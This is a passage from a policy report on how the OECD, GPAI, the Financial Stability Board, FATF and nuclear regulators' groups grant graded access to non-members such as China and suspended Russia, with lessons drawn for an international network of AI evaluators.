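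| Project on measuring carbon mitigation policies | Invitee | 2022 |

An older OECD brochure, *Active with China*, counted eleven bodies and projects in which China was a member, Associate or Participant, and seven legal instruments to which it adhered.

China is partly responsible for two of the low entries. The Council invited it to become a Participant in the Digital Policy Committee in July 2006, but nearly seventeen years later the committee's plan still listed China as an Invitee "until the invitation is accepted". The Council also offered it Associate status in the carbon project in June 2022, which China had not accepted by September 2025. India and Indonesia had also left similar invitations to the digital committee open since 2013.

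The published plans give no reason, but the cost, €14,100 a year, is unlikely to be one. A Participant must supply information when the committee requires it but has no part in decisions, so a government that can already attend as a guest may see little to gain from becoming one. China's absence from a body does not prove that the members kept it out, which is also relevant to the disputed record of the Bletchley summit.

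### Equal footing in the tax project

China accepted much heavier obligations in the project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). BEPS refers to the ways multinational companies book profits in low-tax countries, which shrinks the amount other countries can tax. The G20, to which China belongs, started the project, and the OECD ran it.

The Council used a rule that lets it invite non-members to join a single project as Associates. In July 2013 it approved eight Associates, all G20 countries outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China exchanged letters with the OECD on 31 July. It did not have to become an Associate of the parent committee, where it remains a Participant.

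Associates joined the BEPS Project on what the OECD calls an "equal footing" with its members. Both were called Members of the project, and Associates could take part in its decisions as well as its discussions. They paid an annual fee, which is €63,200 in 2026 for the original eight Associates. The OECD expected them to associate themselves with the outcome, but any of them could state otherwise, so joining at the start did not commit China to rules it had not seen.

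Chinese and OECD officials said repeatedly that China and other emerging economies were for the first time redesigning tax rules with the main OECD countries "as equals", according to the International Tax Review's *China at the forefront of global BEPS implementation*. The accounting firm PwC's *News Flash* reports that a Chinese tax official told a conference that about 50 of her administration's staff had taken part and that China had sent the OECD more than 1,000 comments, many of them reflected in the final reports. These figures are the Chinese administration's own and do not show how much any comment changed. Even so, comments on that scale mean that Chinese officials were working on drafts, which an Invitee could not have done on the same terms.

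Equality within the project did not extend to the parent committee. In November 2025 everyone on the committee's bureau, including the chair and deputy chair, came from OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Committee on Fiscal Affairs*. Argentina, the only Associate of the whole committee, was entitled to a seat on the bureau but did not hold one.

Critics of the project object that countries which joined later had to adopt standards already written. The conditions of entry support this objection. In May 2016, after the project had published its main package of measures, the Council invited a large group of other countries as Associates, on condition that they commit to the "comprehensive BEPS package" and implement it consistently. Unlike these newcomers, the original eight had been free to dissent from the result. More than 80 countries and territories have joined on these terms, including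 Hong Kong and Macau as separate Associates. Dozens of others, such as Algeria, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, had still not accepted their invitations in 2025.

The objection applies less to work done since 2016. The enlarged group, called the Inclusive Framework on BEPS, also develops new standards and monitors how countries apply the package, and later Associates can take part in both. They pay less, €24,400 a year. Equal footing thus gave them a say in later work, though they could not reopen the package itself.

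A Chinese evaluator entering the Network now would be in a similar position, too late to influence the July 2026 guidance but perhaps in time to help draft the next round of guidance, on AI agents.

### The AI working party and the Global Partnership on AI

China has minimal status in one of the OECD's two AI bodies, and the OECD has published no status for it in the other. The first is the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, which directs the Digital Policy Committee's work on national AI policies, accountability and measurement. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, its members are mainly AI policy officials nominated by OECD governments. China is an Invitee in the committee and all its working parties, so this working party could invite it to a meeting. The committee's plan does not show whether it has ever done so.

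Kenya has the same Invitee status in the same committee and is a full member of the Network, so a low rank at the OECD has not prevented a country from joining.

The second body is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fifteen founding members launched in 2020 to promote responsible AI. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists every member of the Network except Kenya as a GPAI member, but does not list China. The merger also made China's Invitee status less useful, because GPAI's Plenary, a meeting of all its members, now adopts the programme of work on AI.

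*Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024), the concept note for the merger, defined equal footing more fully than the OECD had for the tax project. It provides for "no distinctions or disparities between members" in discussions, decisions or the choice of new members and observers, and for nationals of every member to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. Non-members of the OECD formally join as Associates, for a fee of €20,500 in 2026, but the partnership calls them members. Singapore, which was only a Participant in the Digital Policy Committee in 2023, therefore has the same standing in GPAI as the United States.

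A country outside the partnership can attend the Plenary as an observer if all members agree. It may join the discussion but not take part in decisions. The OECD's current description of the Plenary lists business, civil society, trade unions, technical experts and international organisations as observers, but no outside governments. The partnership's ministers can also invite a country to discuss a particular theme.

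Two other forms of access do not require permanent status. The secretariat may invite experts into the partnership's working groups, in addition to those members nominate, partly to balance the regions represented. A Chinese scientist could in principle join a project this way without the Chinese government taking part. Countries that have applied for membership may also receive invitations to meetings while members consider their applications. Delegates get papers three weeks before a Plenary, and the public sees finished work only after members have approved and declassified it, so either form of access could let an outsider see work early.

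Full membership of GPAI would be harder for China to obtain. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and show that it plays a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Existing members then decide by consensus. China has many experts to nominate. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's, but GPAI requires adherence to the OECD text itself. Any reluctant member could cite the human rights condition to justify an objection, although members have not applied it strictly enough to exclude Saudi Arabia, which joined in February 2026, according to the OECD's history of the partnership.

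### Russia's suspension

Russia was a Participant in several OECD committees and an Associate in the tax project when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, the OECD Council formally ended Russia's accession process, which had been on hold since 2014, and asked the Secretary-General to close the Moscow office. It also stopped inviting Russia to ministerial meetings and to bodies in which Russia was an Invitee (OECD, 2022). On 8 March it suspended Russia and Belarus from all OECD bodies with immediate effect, according to the OECD (2022) statement on further measures. The decision shut both countries out of talks on tax, business regulation and trade, according to *The Hill*'s article *OECD suspends Russia, Belarus from any participation*.

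Invitees were the easiest to exclude. The Council could stop inviting Russia to the Trade Committee the day after the invasion of Ukraine, but it took another eleven days to suspend Russia's standing places on committees. That was still far quicker than the ordinary procedure. The partnership rules now in force, which the Council revised four months later, provide for twelve months' notice, or for suspension when a Partner repeatedly fails to meet its obligations, such as paying its fees. They do not cover suspension for invading another country. The Council evidently treats that as a political decision for itself, and Russia, as a non-member, had no vote in the Council.

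The Council left Russia on the lists despite the suspension. The OECD's plan for the tax committee still shows Russia as a Participant and a BEPS Associate, with a footnote recording the suspension, and the plan for the Regulatory Policy Committee has a similar entry. The Council could therefore restore Russia's place by lifting the suspension, without negotiating a new invitation.

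## Non-members in the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Action Task Force

The OECD decides on non-members one committee at a time, whereas the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) each take a single approach for the whole organisation. The FSB, which coordinates the national authorities that regulate banks and markets, admitted China as a full member in 2009 and consults dozens of non-member countries through regional groups. The FATF, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, admitted China as an observer in 2005, examined its laws and made it a member in 2007.

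### China's entry to the FSB

The FSB replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the Group of Seven (G7) rich countries had given its mandate in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the larger G20, which includes China, took over as sponsor. Its leaders broadened the Forum's mandate at their London summit in April 2009. According to Digital Watch's *Financial Stability Board*, the new body drew its officials from the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of G20 countries, plus a few other financial centres.

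China therefore helped remake the body and did not have to apply to join it. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) contains no probationary stage for new members. Its list of members, last amended in 2018, covers 24 countries and territories plus the European Union. Like the United States, China has three authorities on the list: its finance ministry, its central bank, and its banking and insurance regulator. Hong Kong's monetary authority is listed separately.

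Members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews. The Plenary, the meeting of all members, makes every decision by consensus, including those on membership. China can therefore hold up a standard or candidate it opposes.

### Regional groups for the countries outside

In its first charter, of September 2009, the FSB offered non-members consultation through "regional outreach activities". A year later it proposed permanent groups, in an announcement that Mondo Visione reprinted as *Financial Stability Board Proposes To Establish Regional Consultative Groups* (2010). The FSB argued that if only some countries apply a reform, financial business can move to places with weaker rules (regulatory arbitrage). It also argued that reforms meant for use everywhere must suit countries with different legal systems and less capacity to supervise banks.

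The FSB set up six Regional Consultative Groups in 2011, for the Americas, Asia, the Commonwealth of Independent States, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. They include about 70 jurisdictions that are not FSB members and typically meet twice a year. FSB members also sit in the groups for their own regions. The Asia group has 17 jurisdictions, eight of them FSB members, including China and Hong Kong. The FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* does not list Taiwan in any group.

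In each group, the non-members choose one co-chair and the FSB members choose the other, both for two-year terms. In August 2026 the co-chairs for Asia were the governor of Australia's central bank and a deputy governor of Vietnam's. Vietnam has no part in the FSB's decisions, but its official was helping to run a group that included China.

Non-member countries in the groups have duties much like those of members. The FSB expects them to implement international standards and undergo assessments such as those of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, but they have no part in adopting the standards.

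Non-members can also take part in the FSB's own meetings and working groups. The FSB's procedural guidelines (2021) describe which papers they receive through some of these routes.

| Route | Who decides | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Place in a regional group | Standing arrangement | Plenary documents within 14 days after the meeting, unless members have objected to sharing them |
| Plenary, as a group's non-member co-chair | FSB Chair, by invitation | All Plenary documents, at the same time as members |
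| Plenary, as an occasional guest | FSB Chair, after consulting members; for all or part of a meeting | No general rule |
| Working group | The group's chair, in consultation with the chair of the parent body | The working group's own documents, on a secure website |

Members and any non-member co-chair attending a Plenary normally get the final documents at least eight weekdays beforehand. Other non-members, including the regional groups, may have to wait until two weeks after the meeting, when the Plenary may already have adopted the text. The regional groups can then comment on how a policy would work in their region, but they have little chance of changing it unless they saw an earlier draft.

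An FSB member that wants to withhold a paper from the regional groups must tell the secretariat before the Plenary, so that the members can discuss the objection. At the OECD, a committee's chair can close an item to a Participant without giving a reason. Under the FSB's method, members must argue for secrecy one document at a time. They must also examine each document before the meeting, which would burden a small network producing many test results.

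The guidelines also make plenary and working group discussions confidential, and the FSB does not publish summaries of its meetings. Nobody may pass on non-public data without the written consent of the party that supplied it, unless the law requires disclosure. The guidelines are statements of good practice, however, and neither they nor the charter creates legal obligations.

### How much influence non-members have had

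Under the 2010 plan, non-members could prepare papers for the Plenary, but the co-chair from an FSB member country would introduce them. The FSB has since given non-members more chances to speak for themselves. In 2020 a working group of member and non-member officials, co-chaired by a Canadian and a Botswanan central banker, reviewed the regional groups. It found that members and non-members both valued the groups, partly because few other regional forums bring together bank supervisors, market regulators and finance ministries (FSB, 2020).

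That finding came from the participants, and the FSB's summary does not name any standard that non-members had changed. As remedies, the FSB agreed to involve non-members early, through working groups, surveys and workshops, and to make it easier for the co-chairs to contribute to Plenary discussions. It also agreed to hold its forum on emerging and developing economies, last held in 2017, every year. These remedies are more informative than the finding, because the review probably would not have recommended earlier involvement if non-members were already shaping policies while members drafted them.

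As one remedy, the FSB has included a heading in its template for setting up working groups since April 2021 on whether and how non-members from the regional groups may take part. The founders of each group now have to consider the question, though they can still exclude non-members.

The FSB still depends on countries outside it. In August 2026, when it appointed the governor of Saudi Arabia's central bank to lead its regional engagement, the FSB (2026) said that meaningful progress on crypto-assets, stablecoins and cross-border payments required a good understanding of non-member jurisdictions. A company can issue a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, from a country with no seat in the FSB. Members therefore have a practical reason to consult non-members, even though non-members cannot block a decision.

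Regional groups would suit China poorly in the AI evaluator network. The FSB designed them for dozens of countries, many with small financial sectors, after it had already admitted the large emerging economies as members. An Asia-Pacific group of the Network would contain four members (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea), and China would be by far the largest non-member. The United States might find it easier to accept Chinese officials in a group without American officials. China, a full member of the FSB, could reasonably see the same arrangement as a way of keeping it out of the main Network.

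### China's trial period at FATF

Unlike the FSB's groups, FATF used observer status to test whether a country was ready to join. Its members agree on standards for detecting and punishing money laundering, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Teams of experts then assess how well each country applies these standards, in a review called a mutual evaluation.

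In the early 2000s, many specialists considered China a haven for money launderers, and late in 2004 a European regulator described its part in international efforts as "minimal", according to *FATF invite for China*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net. FATF officials nevertheless chose to engage with Beijing. Jane Moir of the *South China Morning Post* reported that FATF had sent an inspection team before granting China observer status, and that China would have to pass the anti-money-laundering law it was drafting before it could become a member.

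China attended a FATF plenary as an observer for the first time in February 2005. FATF (2005) listed three commitments that the Chinese authorities had made:

- to implement the FATF recommendations, at that time forty on money laundering and nine on terrorist financing;
- to undergo a mutual evaluation;
- to play an active role against money laundering and terrorist financing, regionally and worldwide.

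FATF would consider China eligible for membership only after a successful evaluation. Both sides thus knew from the start that observer status was meant to lead to membership, and what China had to do to qualify. In October 2004, China had also helped found the Eurasian Group, a regional body that applies FATF standards, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

The Financial Action Task Force and the Eurasian Group evaluated China jointly. When the Eurasian Group discussed the report, its chairman said the plenary would change the text only in exceptional circumstances. This probably left China, a founding member of the group, little chance to soften the findings there.

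The results were mixed. China fully met eight of the 49 recommendations, largely or partially met 32 and failed to meet nine, according to the Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007). The United Kingdom, which FATF assessed at about the same time, fully met 24. The FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) identified several gaps:

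- Investigators could not obtain information on beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or controls a company.
- China had no separate mechanism for freezing terrorist assets before an attack.
- Prosecutors rarely pursued money laundering as a crime in its own right, and the law did not punish people for laundering the proceeds of their own crimes.
- The rules covered a broad range of financial institutions but too few other businesses and professions.

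FATF admitted China anyway in June 2007, when it adopted the report. According to Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007), FATF praised China's "remarkable progress" but said that much work remained, and noted that China had proposed a detailed programme for dealing with the problems. China had passed its first anti-money-laundering law late in 2006 and issued more detailed rules on 11 June 2007, less than three weeks before FATF announced its admission. This timing suggests that the prospect of membership sped up the work, though it cannot have been the only cause, since China was already drafting the law before it became an observer.

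A "successful" evaluation therefore meant one that showed credible progress and a plan. The same was probably true when the ICH admitted China's drug regulator before the regulator had fully aligned its rules. After its own evaluation, FATF placed China under enhanced follow-up, which required a progress report at every plenary. In October 2008 it moved China to annual reports, and it later ended regular follow-up once China had raised its most important ratings to a level equivalent to "largely compliant", according to the FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

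FATF continued to evaluate China after admitting it, using the same kind of review it had used to decide on entry. In 2019, more than a decade after admission, an evaluation found that China had the foundation for a sound system but should strengthen its financial intelligence unit, according to Caixin Global's *China Gets Passing Grade From International Review of Its Anti-Money Laundering Efforts* (2019).

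### Shared methods and separate intelligence

A financial intelligence unit is a national office that analyses reports of suspicious transactions. These units share information on particular accounts and suspects with their foreign counterparts under their own arrangements, as do police forces. Many units belong to the Egmont Group, an association separate from FATF. A seat in the FATF plenary does not entitle a country to another country's case files.

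FATF members share the standards, the assessment method and the conclusions about each country's system. The major findings on China in 2007 concerned its laws, its institutions and how its prosecutors worked, and included no names of suspects or bank customers. In 2019 FATF could also criticise how China used financial intelligence without passing on the intelligence itself. FATF has issued guidance on how countries should exchange information about illicit cash crossing borders, but it leaves the exchange to the countries concerned.

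AI evaluators could separate methods from sensitive material in a similar way. The Network could discuss how to report uncertainty or document a test with a Chinese observer present, while two members exchanged results on an unreleased model through a separate agreement. This separation would be harder to maintain than in finance because some evaluation methods are themselves sensitive. A government that knows exactly how FATF will assess it can pass by improving its laws, which is FATF's aim, but a developer that obtains a held-out (secret) test set can raise its model's score without making the model safer. Some elicitation techniques also show a reader how to get dangerous help from a model.

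### Russia's suspension from FATF

FATF removed Russia's rights in stages and took almost exactly a year after the invasion of Ukraine to suspend it, whereas the OECD took less than two weeks.

In June 2022 FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership. It also stopped Russia from supplying assessors or other experts for peer reviews. That October, FATF excluded Russia from current and future project teams and from attending meetings of regional bodies as a FATF member (FATF, 2022). On 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership. It had never suspended a member before, according to *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation’s Membership* (2023), a note by the law firm Debevoise.

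Russia lost its rights in roughly the reverse of the order in which China had gained them. China could attend meetings before it could take part in decisions, while Russia lost its part in decisions first, then its place in project work, and finally its membership. For eight months Russia was a member in name but in effect close to an observer. FATF did not need a separate category for this because it could remove rights individually.

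When FATF suspended Russia, it still held the country accountable for implementing the standards and required it to keep paying its dues, according to its statement on the suspension, reprinted a year later in FATF (2024). Russia also kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, which includes China, and so still had a route into the wider system. FATF undertook to consider at every plenary whether to lift or change the restrictions. Ukraine's financial monitoring service (SFMS) reported in *The FATF Plenary confirmed further suspension of Russia’s membership* that the suspension continued after the October 2023 plenary.

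The FSB has not gone as far. In August 2026, its regional page still listed a Russian deputy finance minister as co-chair of the CIS group. The charter has no article on suspending a member, and since the Plenary works by consensus, Russia could presumably resist its own removal. A body that may want to exclude a participant later should therefore agree on the procedure before admitting it.

### Whether the reason for admitting China applies to AI evaluation

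The argument for bringing China into FATF was that money launderers look for places where nobody checks, so a large economy outside the system weakens the controls of every country inside it. The FSB made a similar argument for its regional groups, since a bank can escape a strict rule by booking business elsewhere. In both cases, the members' rules could not work fully unless non-members applied them too.

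Most of the Network's current work does not depend on China in this way. If British evaluators measure whether a model can write malicious software, the result is equally valid whether or not evaluators in Beijing use the same method. Members can also test many Chinese models without help from China, because the developers publish the weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run a model. Chinese cooperation would matter more for unreleased models, which any government would be least willing to share.

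The comparison is stronger for the harm models can cause. Someone can use a poorly tested model from one country to attack computers in another, much as a criminal can send money through a country with weak banks. So members have an interest in how well Chinese evaluators test, even if their own tests are excellent. But a Chinese institute doesn't need a seat to follow the Network's published guidance, though a seat might make Beijing more willing to use it.

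Competition could strengthen the case for admitting China in future. If members required companies to pass certain tests before releasing a model, those companies would complain that Chinese rivals could skip the tests. This would be the AI equivalent of regulatory arbitrage, and it would make common testing methods much more valuable. The Network's guidance is currently voluntary, so members lose little competitively by leaving China out.

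FATF could also offer and threaten more than the Network can. In 2005 its list of uncooperative countries consisted of Myanmar, Nauru and Nigeria, and it called on financial institutions to scrutinise transactions with them. China was not on the list, but any government with growing financial links abroad had a reason to be in good standing with FATF. Exclusion from the Network does not shut Chinese AI companies out of any market, so Beijing has less reason to accept an outside examination of its evaluators as a condition of joining.

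## Graded access among nuclear safety regulators

China can sit in FATF meetings because offices outside FATF hold the intelligence on suspects and bank accounts. Nuclear safety regulators have worked more closely with China. From 2006 to 2021, regulators from the United States, Britain, France, China and other countries compared their reviews of particular reactor designs, under rules that allowed them to exchange the manufacturers' trade secrets.

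A nuclear safety regulator is the national authority that licenses and inspects reactors to prevent accidents and releases of radiation. Regulators meet in several overlapping groups, and China's status in them ranges from full member to outsider.

| Group | Members | Places for others | China's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Nuclear Regulators' Association | Heads of nine national regulators | None on record | Outside |
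| Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association | 18, from European countries with nuclear plants | Associated members and observers | Not eligible for membership |
| Regulators' committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency | All the agency's member countries | Participants, Invitees and one international observer | Invitee, with an open invitation to become a Participant |
| Multinational Design Evaluation Programme | Regulators of countries building or planning new reactors | One international body takes part | Full member since 2006 |

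### Two clubs of senior regulators

The International Nuclear Regulators' Association (INRA) consists of the most senior regulators from Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They meet at least once a year, according to *International Nuclear Regulators' Association*, a page from the Canadian regulator, CNSC. In 2017, when the same nine countries belonged, the French regulator, ASN, described the group as a forum for informal discussion, with a presidency that passed to a different country each year.

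According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Nuclear Regulators Association (INRA)*, INRA dates from 1997 and is meant for countries with "mature" civilian nuclear programmes. China had few reactors then, so it may not have qualified, but it now has one of the world's largest fleets and is still not a member. Russia already had a large fleet in 1997 and is not a member either, so a mature programme cannot be the only requirement. Like the Network, INRA has no public procedure for admitting new members.

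The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a more graded structure. Its signatories are the heads of regulators in European countries with nuclear plants (*Terms of Reference of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association*, 2023), so China cannot be a member. The signatories agree on common safety requirements, called reference levels, and compare how well each country has put them into its own rules. The association had ten countries in 1999 and now has 18 members, two associated members and 12 observers, by its own count.

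Some observers have been neighbours whose reactors could spread radiation across members' territory in a serious accident. Armenia, Russia and Ukraine were observers when the members revised their reference levels after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

WENRA's members also once assessed nuclear safety in countries applying to join the European Union, and EU governments used their reports in the accession talks. WENRA's *Membership* now lists Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, which applied in that period, as full members of WENRA. Much as with China at FATF, outsiders examined both countries before they gained a seat.

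### The Nuclear Energy Agency's committee

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is an OECD agency with 34 member countries. Regulators from these countries meet in the NEA's Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities, which deals with licensing, inspection, supply chains and new types of reactor. China is not a member, but it has been an Invitee in all the bodies under the NEA's Steering Committee since October 2013.

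The Steering Committee has also invited China to become a Participant in the regulators' committee. China had not accepted by May 2025, according to the OECD's participation plan for the agency, which again gives no reason. The NEA's current entry for the committee lists India as its only Participant. China has thus yet to accept at least three OECD invitations to a higher status, including those from the digital policy committee and the carbon project.

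Three Chinese bodies have their own agreements with the agency. The China Atomic Energy Authority signed a declaration in 2013 that covers safety, reactor designs and radioactive waste, according to the NEA (2013). The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), China's regulator, signed a memorandum in 2014 on sharing experience of licensing and oversight. The National Energy Administration signed another memorandum in 2017. The agency's invitations to China must be consistent with these agreements, so meetings on regulation and on energy policy can involve different Chinese officials.

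### One working group for each reactor design

In the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), by contrast, China was a full member from the start. The programme grew out of cooperation in 2005 between American, French and Finnish regulators on licensing the EPR, a large French-German reactor. Ten regulators, including China's, took part from 2006, and membership reached 16 by 2017, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021*. The agency provides the programme's secretariat. Members share information and try to agree on technical questions, but each regulator alone decides whether to license a reactor in its own country.

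Most of the work took place in groups devoted to a single reactor design.

| Design | Origin | Regulators in the group | What happened to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | France and Germany | Canada, China, Finland, France, India, UK, US; Sweden until 2019 | Work moved to the NEA's regulators' committee |
| AP1000 | United States | Canada, China, India, UK, US | Closed in 2021 |
| APR1400 | South Korea | South Korea, United Arab Emirates, US; Finland at first | Closed in 2021 |
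| ABWR | Japan and United States | Japan, Sweden, UK, US; Finland at first | Moved to the NEA's regulators' committee in 2018 |
| VVER | Russia | China, Hungary, India, Russia, Türkiye; Finland until 2022 | Active |
| HPR1000 | China | Argentina, China, South Africa; UK until 2022 | Active |

To join the programme, a regulator's country must have committed to building a new reactor or have firm plans to build one. The regulator fills in a questionnaire, and the existing members decide by consensus whether to admit it. The test for joining a design group is looser. Under the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022), a regulator must be interested in the design and "willing and capable of contributing positively" to the work. Three interested regulators are enough to start a group, as they were in 2015 (NEA, 2015).

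A regulator can join the group for a reactor design without reviewing that design. South Africa, for example, belongs to the HPR1000 group but has not chosen a reactor. Most participants, though, were dealing with a licence application or a construction site, and some left when their project ended. Finland left the APR1400 and ABWR groups after its Olkiluoto 4 reactor was cancelled in 2015.

Choosing participants by project made membership less of a political judgement. China joined the United States in the group on the AP1000, which both countries' regulators had to assess, but was not in the groups on two designs that it was not building. Admitting China to the AP1000 group and leaving it out of the ABWR group did not require anyone to judge whether it was trustworthy in general.

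The programme also had three groups on issues common to many designs: industrial codes, digital control systems and the inspection of component manufacturers. Members of the inspection group tried a form of joint testing, in which one regulator inspected a manufacturer under its own rules while others took an active part. Each regulator could then use the results that applied under its own regulations.

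### Who had to consent to sharing a vendor's data

Reactor vendors give regulators a lot of information they would not want competitors to see. MDEP's members have a written protocol for exchanging it, most recently reissued in January 2022. The protocol covers technical and commercial trade secrets that the supplying regulator has explicitly marked as proprietary. It excludes information that is already public or that the recipient worked out independently.

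A regulator that receives proprietary information must:

- use it only for the programme's agreed work;
- limit it to working groups that need it, and to staff and outside technical experts with a "need to know";
- obtain the supplying regulator's consent before giving it to anyone else;
- warn the supplying regulator before disclosing anything that domestic law forces it to release;
- keep protecting it after leaving the programme, or after the programme ends.

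A regulator that cannot meet the restrictions has to tell the supplier, which then decides whether to share. The protocol does not oblige members to share any particular document, so an American official could withhold a file from Beijing.

Under the protocol, the regulator that supplied a document decides whether to consent to sharing it. The vendor has no formal say, although the regulator's own law may require it to ask the vendor first. The NEA reported that the terms for sharing differ between member countries, and that members must also consider export licences and commercial interests. It recognised that vendors and plant operators might worry about how many members could open the programme's electronic library, so it limited access to participating regulators and made sure that companies knew about the limit.

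Every member can use the library's general area, while each design group has a restricted area for its own regulators, according to the NEA's *Annual Report Covering Activities from July 2021 to June 2023* (2026). If a country outside the programme asks for proprietary material, the secretariat must get permission from the country that supplied it or refer the request to that country. The secretariat can decide on requests for other documents itself.

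These safeguards rely heavily on trust. The protocol contains no penalties and no procedure for checking that a recipient has complied. Its drafters acknowledged that agreements between two countries are the most efficient basis for sharing such data, and they wrote the protocol partly for members that had no such agreement. Regulators that leave keep their access to the library. The arrangement was good enough for reactor designs, where a leak would mainly cause commercial harm, but it would protect secret AI test questions poorly.

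### What the groups published

When members of a group agreed on a safety question, they could write up their conclusion as a common position. The programme's governing board then endorsed the text, and the secretariat published it online. Regulators did not have to follow it, and those that chose to adopt it did so through their own country's normal process. Members published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports between 2006 and 2021.

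One common position of the EPR group, for example, concerned the containment, the strong building around the reactor. The EPR's containment has two areas so that staff can enter the outer one while the reactor is running, and the regulators examined how gases would mix between the two in an accident. The paper is public, but proprietary calculations can stay in the restricted library.

Another common position concerned tests that operators carry out only on the first plant of a given type. In it, members advised companies that wanted a regulator to accept such a test from an earlier plant instead of requiring a repeat. The AP1000 group later published lessons from applying this guidance. Accepting another country's test is harder than agreeing on how to run one, since the regulator must trust both the method and the people who used it. The AP1000 regulators had a good basis for that trust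 because the American, British and Chinese authorities each fully assessed the design and found it acceptable under their own regulations.

### Four groups on designs built in China

Four of the six design groups dealt with reactors that China was building, and its regulator belonged to all four. In the EPR, AP1000 and VVER groups, China was buying foreign technology and had much to learn from regulators in the countries that had developed it. The EPR group alone produced eight common positions and seven technical reports.

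In the HPR1000 group, foreign regulators examined a Chinese reactor design, also known as Hualong One, that Chinese companies hoped to sell abroad. Members of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) approved the group in September 2017, with regulators from Argentina, Britain, China and South Africa. Britain's own review of the design ran from January 2017 to 2022.

During that review, the British regulator raised formal concerns, called Regulatory Observations, which the company had to resolve. The group discussed these and the plans for resolving them. The Chinese regulator told the group about its reviews of design changes and about construction events at HPR1000 sites in China. The Chinese regulator therefore has some experience discussing problems in a prominent Chinese technology with foreign officials, as the Network's members would expect a Chinese AI evaluator to do.

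The group published common positions on the lessons of Fukushima, on keeping molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, and on the strainers that stop debris from blocking the emergency cooling system. It also met the design company and the Chinese operators. MDEP regulators invited companies to only selected parts of meetings because the companies' presence could inhibit discussion among the regulators.

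Commercial incentives explain much of this openness. A company that wants to sell a reactor in Britain must satisfy the British regulator anyway, so letting several regulators share information may save it work. An AI developer that sells nothing in China has no comparable reason to let a Chinese evaluator see its data.

### What became of the programme

In 2019 the members decided to end the programme in its existing form by 2022, because the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups were expected to have finished their work. The governing body approved a new structure on 14 December 2021, according to the NEA's *Programme to review new reactor designs enters new phase* (2021). The regulators of Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom continued. The American, French, Canadian, Japanese and South Korean regulators did not continue.

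Finland and Britain left in 2022. The NEA attributes Finland's departure to the cancellation of its Hanhikivi-1 plant, which would have used a Russian design, and Britain's to the cancellation of its planned HPR1000. Six members remained, none of them from the G7.

According to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*, members set up two groups in September 2024, one on small light-water reactors and one on high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. China and Russia belong to both. The NEA still counts six member countries, though it also lists Brazil and India in working groups.

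China's access to Western regulators narrowed when follow-up work on the EPR moved from the MDEP group, where China had been an equal member, to the NEA's regulators' committee, where it is an Invitee. This was partly Beijing's choice, since it could have accepted a higher status. Even so, membership tied to a project lasts only as long as the project, and existing members may continue the work in a body where the outsider has fewer rights. Chinese evaluators who joined a single Network project on equal terms would run the same risk.

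China's regulator still meets its Western counterparts elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *List of Members* (2024) shows that the American, British, Chinese, French and Russian regulators all belonged to a forum on small reactors in April 2024. China's regulator also holds standing meetings with those of Japan and South Korea, both Network members. The three have run a joint emergency drill and set up working groups, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *10th Trilateral Top Regulators Meeting (TRM) on Nuclear Safety and 5th TRM+*.

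### Russia after 2022

The OECD Council suspended Russia from the NEA about a month after suspending it from the OECD's own committees. It made the decision on 11 April 2022, effective 11 May, according to Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022). Russia had belonged to the agency since 2013. It remains suspended, according to the NEA's *Member countries*, and therefore cannot take part in the regulators' committee.

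Russia kept its place in MDEP. In January 2022, a month before the invasion of Ukraine, the members unanimously elected Alexey Ferapontov, deputy chairman of the Russian regulator, to chair the new board. He kept the post until September 2025, when a Turkish official succeeded him and he became vice-chair. NEA staff served as secretariat of a programme with a Russian chairman for more than three years after the agency suspended Russia. In April 2023 the programme held a conference in Türkiye, with participants from the United States, Britain, France and Japan as well as Russia and China.

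The most likely reason is that MDEP belongs to its participating regulators and has its own terms of reference, while the NEA only provides services. A suspension from the NEA would therefore not automatically apply to MDEP. MDEP's terms also contain no procedure for suspending a member, so regulators who objected to Russia could leave but had no ready way to remove it. The Network could face the same difficulty if it ran a project with China under separate terms. Members would need to decide beforehand whether a suspension from the Network also ended a country's part in the project.

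### Safety, security and weapons

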